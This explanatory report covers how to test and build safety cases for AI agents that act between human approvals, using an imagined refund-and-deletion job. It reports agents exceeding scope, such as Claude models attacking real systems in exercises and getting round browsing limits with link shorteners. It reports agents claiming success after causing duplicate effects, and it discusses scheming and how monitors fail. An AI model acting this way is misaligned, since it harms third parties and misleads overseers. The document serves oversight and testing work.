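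With full information, a job with $L$ updates needs at most $2L$ attempts, because each update can fail only once. For the 40 refunds, the limit would be 80. The researchers' service guaranteed that a second attempt would succeed, a guarantee that a payment provider won't make. If customer 23's bank account no longer exists, every attempt will fail, and the company can prove only that the agent will wait safely until somebody finds another way to pay.

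## Testing what happens between approvals

A proof about the account-closing job depends on assumptions about the payment provider, the database and the harness, for example that disabling a key stops the sub-agent. The company has to test those assumptions by running the job and interfering with it.

Most agent benchmarks score task success, meaning whether the right result exists at the end, so they miss much of what can go wrong between approvals. The final balances are correct if an agent refunds customer 23 twice, notices, and recovers the second payment. They are also correct if it skips an approval gate and happens to make the right decision. Zhu and Cai point out that a correctly chosen tool call does not show that anyone authorised it.

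In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents complete a task but repeat some of its effects. Li deliberately caused failures (fault injection) in six simulated services, such as billing and email, and recorded every effect in a ledger outside the agents' reach. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed all their tasks despite the faults, but only 74% to 79% of their runs had no repeated effects. In the main experiment, which covered more models, agents that had caused a duplicate reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

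A test of the interval needs at least five measurements, all taken from the services' own records:

| Measurement | In the account-closing job |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe effects | Wrong, repeated or misdirected refunds and emails, including any that the agent later corrects |
| Asking | How often the agent asks when it should, and how often it asks needlessly |
| Safe stops | The share of stops that leave a safe state for the 17 hours until morning |
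| Time to stop | The seconds, and the number of further effects, between the order to stop and the last effect |
| Recovery | The share of restarts that end with exactly 40 correct refunds and 40 emails, and the time and human help they need |

### Stopping the agent after each of the 81 effects

The company can test stopping directly, in a copy of its systems where no money moves and no email leaves. For each number $k$ from 1 to 81, the tester does the following:

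1. Reset the accounts, the payment service and the mail server to the same starting point.
2. Run the agent until the $k$-th effect appears in the ledger, then stop it with the same control an employee would use.
3. Record when the last effect takes place. If the agent produces an effect every three seconds and the harness needs ten seconds to disable the key, about three more get through.
4. Check the four conditions for a safe state: the data rules, the list of pending effects, the credentials, and an owner with enough time for each open effect.
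5. Move the simulated clock forward 17 hours while nobody acts, and look for new effects.
6. Restart the job and compare the final ledger with the approved list.

The fifth step would expose the sub-agent that repeats a refund at 16:10 and the scheduled job that locks customers out at 18:00. A test that ended when the agent halted would miss both. Of the 81 stops, 40 come just after a refund, when one customer has received the money but not the email explaining it. These stops can still pass if the unsent email is on the list of open effects and somebody is responsible for sending it.

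A stop can also arrive while a call is in progress. To test this, the company can cut the connection after the agent sends each request and run three cases, in which the request is lost, carried out immediately, or carried out two hours later. This adds $3 \times 81 = 243$ runs, for a total of 324.

The criteria in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* also cover the agent's own behaviour. A run is unsafe if the agent acknowledges the stop but keeps working, and the agent may not invent permission to resume.

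The company should then vary the circumstances around the gates:

| Variation | What the tester does | Result that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed approval | Leaves the deletion request unanswered for two days | The harness releases the locks and treats silence as a refusal |
| Refused approval | Rejects the deletion | No record disappears by any route, including overwriting its contents |
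| Changed data | Adds an order for customer 31 after the approval | Customer 31's record survives |
| Lost reply | Lets the 17th refund through but suppresses the confirmation | Customer 17 receives one refund, and the list shows it as unconfirmed until someone checks |

Refusals need particular attention because, as with action filters, a blocked agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

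Published benchmarks cover little of this. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which is built from 165 web tasks. A user's message arrives 60% of the way through the task and adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement, and the score is whether the agent completes the revised task. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of cases within 30 further actions, and the other five models in 23% to 44%. These are 2025 models, so current ones may well do better. The benchmark doesn't test stopping, or check whether someone could have left the half-finished task alone overnight.

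### Tools that time out after acting

Fault injection has produced better evidence on lost replies. Li's study covered 25,930 runs, nine models and twelve types of fault. In some pairs of runs, the agent received the same timeout message in both, but the action had taken place in only one.

The results depended on whether the agent could find out what had happened. When the action was complete and only the reply was missing, six strong models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way and arrived 90 seconds later, the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was repeated in 74% of runs, and the agent saw no error.

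Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose the 17th refund times out. In one world the request is lost, and in another it goes through after a delay $\delta$. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually try again in the first world, say within time $T$. Let $\lambda$ be the time a completed refund takes to show up in the payment records. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, every check the agent makes before trying again gives the same answer in both worlds, so the agent tries again in both. In the second world, customer 17 then receives the money twice. Letting an agent query the payment provider therefore does not reliably prevent double refunds unless the provider guarantees a maximum delay.

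Waiting helps if that maximum is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking raised the share of runs with every effect done exactly once from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, that share was only 84% even with an hour's wait.

An idempotency key, a code the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it tries again, works better because it lets the service carry out the request only once. When Li changed the simulated services to accept keys for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt. For the account-closing job, the payment provider's support for these keys may matter more than the company's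 choice of model.

One of Li's safeguards, telling the agent that the harness would check before any repeated request, made a strong model perform worse. GPT-6 Sol referred fewer late requests to a human (3% instead of 12%), and its duplicate rate for them rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness's check couldn't detect late requests either. A company should therefore test the agent and its safeguards together. Li also tried a human operator who never answered. The duplicate rate hardly changed (26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered), but those agents were asking about failed calls, not waiting at an approval gate.

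A single run can make a reckless decision look good, since an agent that blindly repeats a refund does no harm if the first request was lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores each decision in every hidden situation that fits what the agent saw. Small changes of wording can also matter. In the paper's tests, when the prompt contained a second, wrong key labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two related models reused the correct key every time. Tests should therefore use the exact tool descriptions that the live agent will see.

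### Preventing duplicates and recovering from a crash

The company needs to know whether customer 17 has been paid, even if a second payment is impossible. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested preventing duplicate effects separately from establishing whether an effect has happened. Xu built a harness with several removable safeguards and injected ten types of fault, including crashes just before and just after an effect. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

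In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler versions of the harness each repeated effects in 117 trials, and the full version in none. Xu then removed only the step that queries the outside service after a crash. The harness still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 trials where the crash came just after the effect. With the step in place, it could determine this in all 100. In a separate set of restarts, the full version recovered in all 138 on Windows and all 138 on Linux, with median times of 1.09 and 0.28 seconds.

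With these safeguards, the full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without a stored record, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. For refunds, leaving actions unresolved is probably the right way to fail, but somebody has to work through them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of errors and controls, similarly concludes that none of the year's new recovery systems removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached an outside service.

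A recovery test should also include a job that has already gone wrong. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares an agent that receives a harmful request directly with one that takes over a run in which the harmful work has already begun. The tools, the target and the starting state are the same in both cases, and protected ledgers record the prohibited changes that each agent makes. In ToolEmu (2024), by contrast, a language model only imitated the tools. Such an imitation can reveal risky choices, but it doesn't reliably show what a real payment system does after a crash.

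### Testing the reviewer and the recovery team

The reviewers need testing too. Anthropic's 1,053 testers saw their planted command in an artificial setting, but a company can plant test requests in its reviewers' ordinary queue. These should resemble errors the agent could make, such as a refund of $315 against a balance of $31.50, an email to a 41st recipient, or a deletion list that includes a customer with a new order. Each one needs a similar but harmless counterpart, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

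The difficult part is keeping the workload realistic. If one refund in 200 is wrong, planting 30 errors at that rate takes 6,000 requests, or 150 jobs of 40 refunds. Planting errors more often is quicker, but reviewers who see one every ten minutes will probably look harder than usual. A large team can share the 6,000 requests, while a small one could plant errors at two rates and see whether the detection rate changes. In either case, the company should place the errors at random and include the end of the day and the busiest hours.

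A recovery drill tests what happens after the stop. The company halts the agent in the test copy on an ordinary evening, contacts the people named on the list of open effects, and times them. They should restore the backup and settle customer 17's case using only that list. For example, the list might allow one hour for unlocking the accounts, but in the drill the owner is asleep and takes eight. Because the lock becomes unacceptable after 24 hours, the state can be held for at most 16 hours and fails its 17-hour requirement.

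### Anthropic's incidents and test isolation

Tests can cause real harm if they aren't properly isolated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened with proper isolation.

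It also faulted the models for tending to explain away signs that the systems were real and for pursuing the exercise recklessly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident one at a time, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Telling an agent that its surroundings are simulated does not isolate it, and may give it a reason to ignore warnings.

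Isolating the account-closing test means using keys that the live payment provider rejects and a mail server that cannot deliver mail. Before each run, a script inside the test environment should try to reach the live systems, and the run should start only if every attempt fails. Another program should watch for outside connections during the run and cut the agent off if it finds one.

The incidents also show how an agent can continue when it should stop. One unreleased research model went looking elsewhere after the test environment shut down its assigned target machine. Anthropic re-ran that situation with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible and the model gave a valid reason. With that instruction, the model gave up within four turns every time. Anthropic also tried reminding Claude Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The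 model stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

A company should therefore give its agent an explicit way to give up and put the stop control in the harness, where it doesn't fade. Its tests should also include jobs that have no legitimate solution, which Anthropic had not tested in this form before the incidents. For example, if customer 23's bank account no longer exists, the agent should report that the refund is impossible. An agent that completes the task by sending the money to another account found in the records fails the test.

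Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and that its report doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of runs searched. The report therefore can't be used to estimate how often such workarounds happen.

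### Why replayed logs can't replace live runs

Replaying old logs is cheaper and safer than running an agent, and it works for some purposes. Xu fed the harness 96 stored model responses, which is a reasonable way to test a harness. Anthropic re-ran its monitors on the incidents and found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three main ones. But we can't tell from a log what the model would have done after the block.

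A log also records only one of the paths the agent might have taken. The unreleased research model stopped attacking a company's systems once it recognised the company as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. Restarting partway through is also imperfect, because the harmful behaviour already in the transcript may encourage more of it, and Anthropic's simulated tool responses could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. Only complete live runs in an isolated copy of that environment avoid both problems.

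### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6 in 10,000. The company can't repair the fault and keep the other 29,999 results, because the repaired system is a different system. A new version of the model also resets the count.

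If all 81 basic interruption runs are clean, they bound the average failure rate across the stopping points at about 3.7%. They show very little about any single point, because each point has had only one run. Bounding the failure rate at 1% for every point would take about 300 clean runs per point, or 24,300 in total.

The bound also assumes that nothing went wrong in the runs counted as clean, but checks can miss failures. If they detect a share $s$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. At a detection rate of 75%, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 would take 40,000 clean runs instead of 30,000, though four incidents are far too few to estimate the detection rate.

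Independence is the weakest assumption, because test runs usually repeat a few situations. Xu's 7,513 trials per system came from only 24 cases. In one comparison, treating the trials as independent gave odds of about 1 in $10^{19}$ that chance explained the full harness's advantage. Counted by case, the full harness did better in 8 of 12 and tied in 4, which gives odds of about 1 in 128. Li corrects for such overlap with an effective number of runs,

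$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the average number of runs per situation and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the company runs 100 versions of the account-closing job 300 times each. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 30,000 runs are worth about 970, and the bound is roughly 1 in 320 instead of 1 in 10,000. If no run fails, the data can't reveal $\rho$, so the company has to assume a value. More versions of the job would help much more than more repetitions.

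The runs must also resemble real use. An attacker will search for an email that misleads the agent, so attacks won't be a random sample of the test emails. Agents may also behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. An agent that handles refunds could instead do better in tests than in real use. The company can find out by applying the same ledger checks to its first live jobs, starting with a few accounts at a time.

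## The safety case for an agent that acts between approvals

By now the company with the 40 dormant accounts could have a verified action filter, results from a few hundred interruption runs and a measured detection rate for its reviewers. It still wouldn't know whether the whole system is acceptably safe. The proof about the filter holds only if every call passes through it, and the detection rate applies only to calls that someone reviews. Engineers combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965.

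### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "no customer receives a refund twice". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. If the evidence is 324 interruption runs without a duplicate refund, the argument has to explain why the simulated payment service behaves enough like the real one for the results to apply.

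Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers often draw their structure as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which arranges the parts as a tree with the main claim at the top. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe GSN in detail in *LLMs as Judges*.

| GSN element | Shape | In the account-closing job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | No customer receives a refund twice |
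| Strategy (a step in the argument) | Parallelogram | Consider retries, restarts and late requests separately |
| Solution (a piece of evidence) | Circle | The ledger from the 324 interruption runs |
| Context | Rounded box | The versions of the agent and payment service in the test |

A hollow diamond under a goal means that the engineers haven't finished that part of the argument.

GSN also has an extension for recording doubts, called defeaters. Suppose the claim is that reviewers catch 90% of wrong refunds, and the evidence is that they caught 27 of 30 planted ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an audit that found many wrong refunds in past jobs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the reviewers knew the day of the test, the 27 catches are weak evidence of how well they do on ordinary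 days, though the claim could still be true.

The closest precedent is UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark or number of test miles. It also requires the developer to measure, after release, whether the claims still hold. UL 4600 covers vehicles with no human driver to supervise them, but the account-closing agent depends on an employee at an approval gate, so its safety case needs a claim about how well that employee performs.

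### What published cases claim about human oversight

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. Part of the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so.

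*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found little support for that premise beyond an intuitive analogy. The reviewers also gave a counterexample that required no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the "model" in its claim included tools and memory, which matter a great deal for an agent.

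The most detailed safety case for a tool-using agent concerns a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write its product software. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) present the case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, a death, or more than one casualty.

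Barrett and colleagues first borrowed DeepMind's premise about oversight, then withdrew it because AI systems differ from people in speed and volume of output. They replaced it with rules for how people should review the code. Two people review each safety-relevant change. Neither is the engineer who prompted the agent, and they don't see the agent's explanation on the first pass. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that these rules protect reviewers from being influenced but don't prevent them from overlooking things. They call for a trial that measures how many faults reviewers catch and whether the rate drops as reviewers work through more changes.

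That trial is one of many pieces of evidence marked "to be gathered". The case does not yet set a target for the share of harmful changes that the checks must catch, and it does not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure. It sets a limit of 1 in 40,000 for harm from honest mistakes but leaves the argument for that limit to a separate safety case. It covers only in outline the harm that the agent causes directly in the company's own systems, without going through product code. These last two gaps matter most for the account-closing job, because wrong refunds are mistakes and take effect directly.

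The *AGENTSAFE* framework (2025) proposes logging every decision at an agent's policy gates and monitoring how often agents escalate and people override them. These rates are easy to collect, but like Claude Code's rejection rates, they don't show whether reviewers are paying attention.

### A safety case for the 40 accounts

A top claim has to be specific enough to be false. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), it should identify the versions of the system, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority, and what risk is acceptable. The company might choose this one:

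*With its current model, harness, permissions and payment provider, the agent can close dormant accounts in batches of 40 and cause an unacceptable harm at most once in five years.*

An unacceptable harm could be refunding the wrong person or deleting an active customer's record, if the company fails to correct the mistake within a day. Disclosing a customer's details to someone else would count as soon as it happened. Six other claims support the top-level claim.

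| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company has identified the hazards | An analysis of each tool and of what keeps running after a halt | Nobody thought of something like the sub-agent that repeats a refund |
| Every relevant tool call passes the gate | Attempts to bypass the gate, and a comparison of its log with the payment provider's records | A new tool, or code that the agent writes, opens another route |
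| The harness executes exactly what the employee approved | Tests with altered, repeated and outdated requests | The approval depended on a fact that the harness doesn't check |
| Reviewers catch enough dangerous actions | Planted errors in the ordinary queue | Real errors are harder to spot than planted ones |
| The system can reach a safe state from every point | Interruption tests and recovery drills | The real payment provider carries out a request later than the test service ever did |
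| Changes reopen the case | A record of every version, and a rehearsed change | The model's supplier changes it without telling the company |

For the first claim, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes starting with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established method in which engineers consider how each command could cause harm if the controller gives it, omits it, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. Applied to the command that disables the agent's key, the method would probably reveal that disabling the key too early leaves the 40 accounts locked. Doshi and colleagues then turn the results into rules on data flows and sequences of tool calls that software can enforce. The analysis makes it harder to miss a hazard in a known command, but it can't cover a tool or sub-agent missing from the engineers' description of the system.

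The claim about reviewers needs a number instead of "enough", and that number depends on how much the other layers catch. The certificate computed from logs doesn't provide this number, because it covers the action filter and not the employee doing the review.

For the last claim, the company could adopt a rule from the RobotCorp case. After any change to the model version, the software around it or the agent's permissions, the agent can propose code changes but not merge them until the checks have passed again. The account-closing agent would similarly draft refunds for an employee to enter by hand. Including the surrounding software seems justified, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model. But the rule only works if the company knows about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that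 suppliers may update their models without notice, so the company should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one.

### From dangerous proposals to harm

The company can now estimate whether it meets its limit of one unacceptable harm in five years, or 0.2 per year. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose it runs 500 such jobs a year, which comes to 20,000 customers, and for one customer in 200 the agent proposes a dangerous refund or deletion. That makes 100 dangerous proposals a year. Four layers stand between a proposal and an unacceptable harm:

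- The action filter lets 20% of dangerous proposals through.
- The automated reviewer misses 10%.
- The employee misses 50%.
- Recovery fails in 10% of cases, meaning that the company doesn't notice and correct the effect within a day.

If the layers fail independently, the expected number of unacceptable harms per year is

$$100 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1.$$

This is one in ten years, which is within the limit. (Misdirected emails would need a separate estimate, because the company can't take them back.)

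Now suppose a faulty data import mixed up some customers' records, so a few active customers appear dormant. The filter looks up the customer in the database and finds nothing wrong. The automated reviewer and the employee see the same record, and the nightly check compares the deletions with the same database, so all four layers miss the error.

Let $b$ be the share of dangerous proposals that defeat every layer in this way, and let $m_i$ be the overall miss rate of layer $i$. To keep each overall miss rate unchanged, layer $i$ must miss a share $(m_i - b)/(1 - b)$ of the remaining proposals. If the layers are independent for those, the expected number of harms is

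$$100\left[b + (1-b)\prod_{i=1}^{4} \frac{m_i - b}{1 - b}\right].$$

With $b = 0.03$, the two estimates compare as follows:

| After this layer | Dangerous proposals left, independent layers | Dangerous proposals left, 3% defeat all layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action filter | 20 | 20 |
| Automated reviewer | 2 | 4.2 |
| Employee | 1 | 3.6 |
| Recovery | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The estimate rises about 30-fold, from one harm in ten years to about three per year. Every layer has the same miss rate in both columns, so testing the four layers separately would not reveal the difference. Better reviewers would hardly reduce the second estimate. Halving the employee's miss rate halves the first estimate but lowers the second only from 3.04 to 3.02 harms per year.

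To get below 0.2, the company would need another layer that stops about 94% of what remains. That layer would have to use information from outside the database. For example, the company could write to customers a month before deletion and ask them to object if they still use the account.

### How often real layers fail together

Recent measurements suggest that how much protection multiple layers provide depends heavily on which ones a company combines. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 fixed rules and several language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected from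 independent errors. When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it too about half the time.

This is a good reason to put a fixed filter beside a model instead of adding a second model. Yang warns that there were too few data to establish that rules and judges are truly independent. The layers also weren't tested against anyone trying to get past them, and someone who had read the rules could word a harmful command so that no rule matched it. On cloud and infrastructure tasks, which the rules weren't designed for, the rules missed 52.9%.

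A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to its value. An extra set of rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but the extra rules caught nothing that had slipped past any combination of three judges. A company choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the actions its existing layers miss.

Referrals to a human can also distort the estimate. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. If the people who received those referrals were like Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands, the true miss rate would be nearly 9%. The 110 commands that both Anthropic's testers and auto mode let through suggest that people and models can also miss the same dangers.

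### Evidence for each step: the Assurance Spine

A safety case written before deployment covers a whole year of jobs. It can't show whether the deletion of customer 31's record at 10:30 today is justified. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a system for such decisions, called the Assurance Spine. Koch designed it for software, firmware and circuit boards, where the consequential steps include merging code and sending a board for manufacture. It works like this:

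1. The company fixes the requirements, the acceptance criteria and the policy before checking begins. Nobody can relax them after a failed check to let the current step through.
2. Each piece of evidence names the claim it supports, the exact version of the thing it is about, its source, and the changes that would make it invalid.
3. A register that the agent can't alter lists what each source is able to establish. A test program can't establish that a human gave approval, for example.
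4. The system checks that the evidence covers everything the claim requires, is current, and comes from a sufficiently independent checker. One failed result blocks the claim, even if other results support it.
5. It records the decision and the reasons in a "gate receipt".
6. Immediately before the effect, it checks again that the version, the policy, the authority and the scope still match, and that nobody has already used the approval.

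In Koch's notation, $\text{Req}(c)$ is the set of properties that claim $c$ requires. For a piece of evidence $e$, the properties that count are those that $e$ claims and that its source is able to establish:

$$\text{TrustedProps}(e) = \text{properties}(e) \cap \text{Cap}(\text{source}(e)).$$

The evidence is sufficient only if the passing items' trusted properties together include everything in $\text{Req}(c)$. Suppose the claim is that the agent may delete customer 31's record, which requires that the customer has no recent orders, that a working backup exists and that a human has approved the deletion. A database query can establish the first and a restoration test the second. The employee's signed approval can establish the third, but a language model's assessment can't, however favorable it is.

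When customer 31 places an order at 10:25, the evidence about orders goes out of date and the deletion has to wait. This works only if somebody has listed new orders as a change that matters. Koch requires more checking when the list is known to be incomplete, but that doesn't help if everybody wrongly believes the list is complete.

The company needs both approaches because they provide different evidence. A gate receipt can prove that an employee approved a refund, but not that they would have noticed if it was wrong. Reviewers could miss 86% of dangerous actions and still produce thousands of flawless receipts. Only measured miss rates, which belong in the safety case, can reveal that. But a good average in the safety case doesn't justify acting on an outdated approval. *Soei* (2026) reports that about one in four sessions in which agents changed code ended without verification, even though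 every session had a human at the end, which is some reason to want checks at each step.

Koch also ranks checkers by independence, from an agent checking its own work to a separate organisation. A second call to an AI system doesn't reach the upper ranks just because it uses another model. The ranking is based on who does the checking, while Yang measures whether errors coincide, so a high-ranking checker can still repeat the error it is meant to catch. For example, an outside auditor who reads the mixed-up database will make the same mistake as the employee.

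There is little evidence for the Assurance Spine itself. Its reference software passes its own tests, but Koch reports no use in production and no evidence that it reduces errors. The Spine also relies on the registers and approval services being trustworthy. Koch proposes a field study to compare the Spine with ordinary review.

### Paper safety

A safety case can make a system look safer than it is. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for rubber-stamping a system. They also discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

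The problem is worse when nobody can list all the hazards. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries and known ways of failing, but people often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. For example, the arithmetic in the first risk estimate above was correct, but a single faulty import would make the estimate 30 times too low. The RobotCorp case includes the claim that the company has identified all residual risks. Barrett and colleagues record a doubt about this claim: using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. They conclude that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve this doubt.

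Length makes a safety case look more rigorous. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting documents. They warn that reviewers of cases this large may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument.

One way to limit the problem is to claim less. Barrett and colleagues first considered general use of the model throughout RobotCorp and found doubts they could not resolve. They narrowed the scope to a coding agent for product developers, then changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to fund more controls and evidence. The account-closing company could restrict its agent to balances under $200 and 40 accounts a day. Refunds of the approved balances could then not exceed $8,000 a day, even if nobody had foreseen the cause of an error. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally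 Required* (2026) adds that when an agent leaves the conditions it is certified for, the system should restrict its plan or hand over to a person. But the system has to recognise that the agent has left those conditions, and it may not if a mixed-up record makes an active customer look dormant. A cap on money also doesn't limit what the agent can disclose in an email.

Independent challenge can find hazards that the developers missed. The review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, with little help from DeepMind, and it produced the Knight Capital example. The review was possible only because DeepMind had published its argument. Barrett and colleagues found further gaps in their own case by comparing it with British government guidance on disloyal employees. They had not considered that the agent might influence staff or help an outsider gain access. Neither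 exercise can show that the list of hazards is complete, but both seem more useful than another check by the people who wrote the case.

Feakins and colleagues propose that a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) applies this to coding agents, with a versioned argument that lists owners, approved scope and the conditions that would invalidate it. Evidence that seriously weakens confidence reopens the argument, even after deployment.

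Monitoring is much better at disproving a safety case than at confirming one. To confirm RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone, a company would need about 30,000 clean three-month periods, or 7,500 years. But the account-closing company's first estimate implies about a 2.5% chance of any unacceptable harm in the first three months, while its second implies about 53%. A single harm in that period would be strong evidence against the first estimate, provided the company learns of it from something other than its own database, such as a customer's complaint.

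Some of the six claims are even easier to disprove. If the payment provider's records contain one refund by the agent that is missing from the gate's log, the claim that every call passes through the gate is false. The company should then stop the agent until it knows how the refund bypassed the gate.

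## What law and standards require, and what could be certified

The company with the 40 accounts chose its own limit of one unacceptable harm in five years, but for some agents the law sets mandatory requirements. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which treats AI systems much like other regulated products. The provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, must show that the system meets the requirements. The deployer uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own work is both provider and deployer.

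### Article 14 and the undefined "safe state"

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14, apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

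The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The account-closing agent is probably not high-risk, but it can illustrate what each would involve.

| What overseers must be able to do | In the account-closing job |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that customer 17 has received two refunds |
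| Remain aware of automation bias | Check the 40th refund as carefully as the first |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "refund complete" means that the money has arrived or only that the agent sent a request |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the deletion, or recover an excess payment |
| Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Stop the job after the 17th refund |

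The last of these is in Article 14(4)(e), which adds that the stop procedure must allow the system to "come to a halt in a safe state". Neither the article nor the Act's list of definitions explains what a safe state is, and the 2026 amendments don't add a definition.

Article 14 refers to a halt of "the system", which here means the AI system. On a narrow reading, an agent that has stopped issuing tool calls complies, even if its sub-agent is about to repeat a refund. Engineering standards instead apply "safe state" to the equipment under control. The purpose of Article 14 favours this broader reading, since a half-finished job can threaten someone's health or rights after the program has stopped. But a provider could defend the narrow reading until a court or an official guideline rejects it. The provision also joins "intervene" and "interrupt" with "or", so a provider might argue that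 it only needs to offer a way to correct the agent while it runs.

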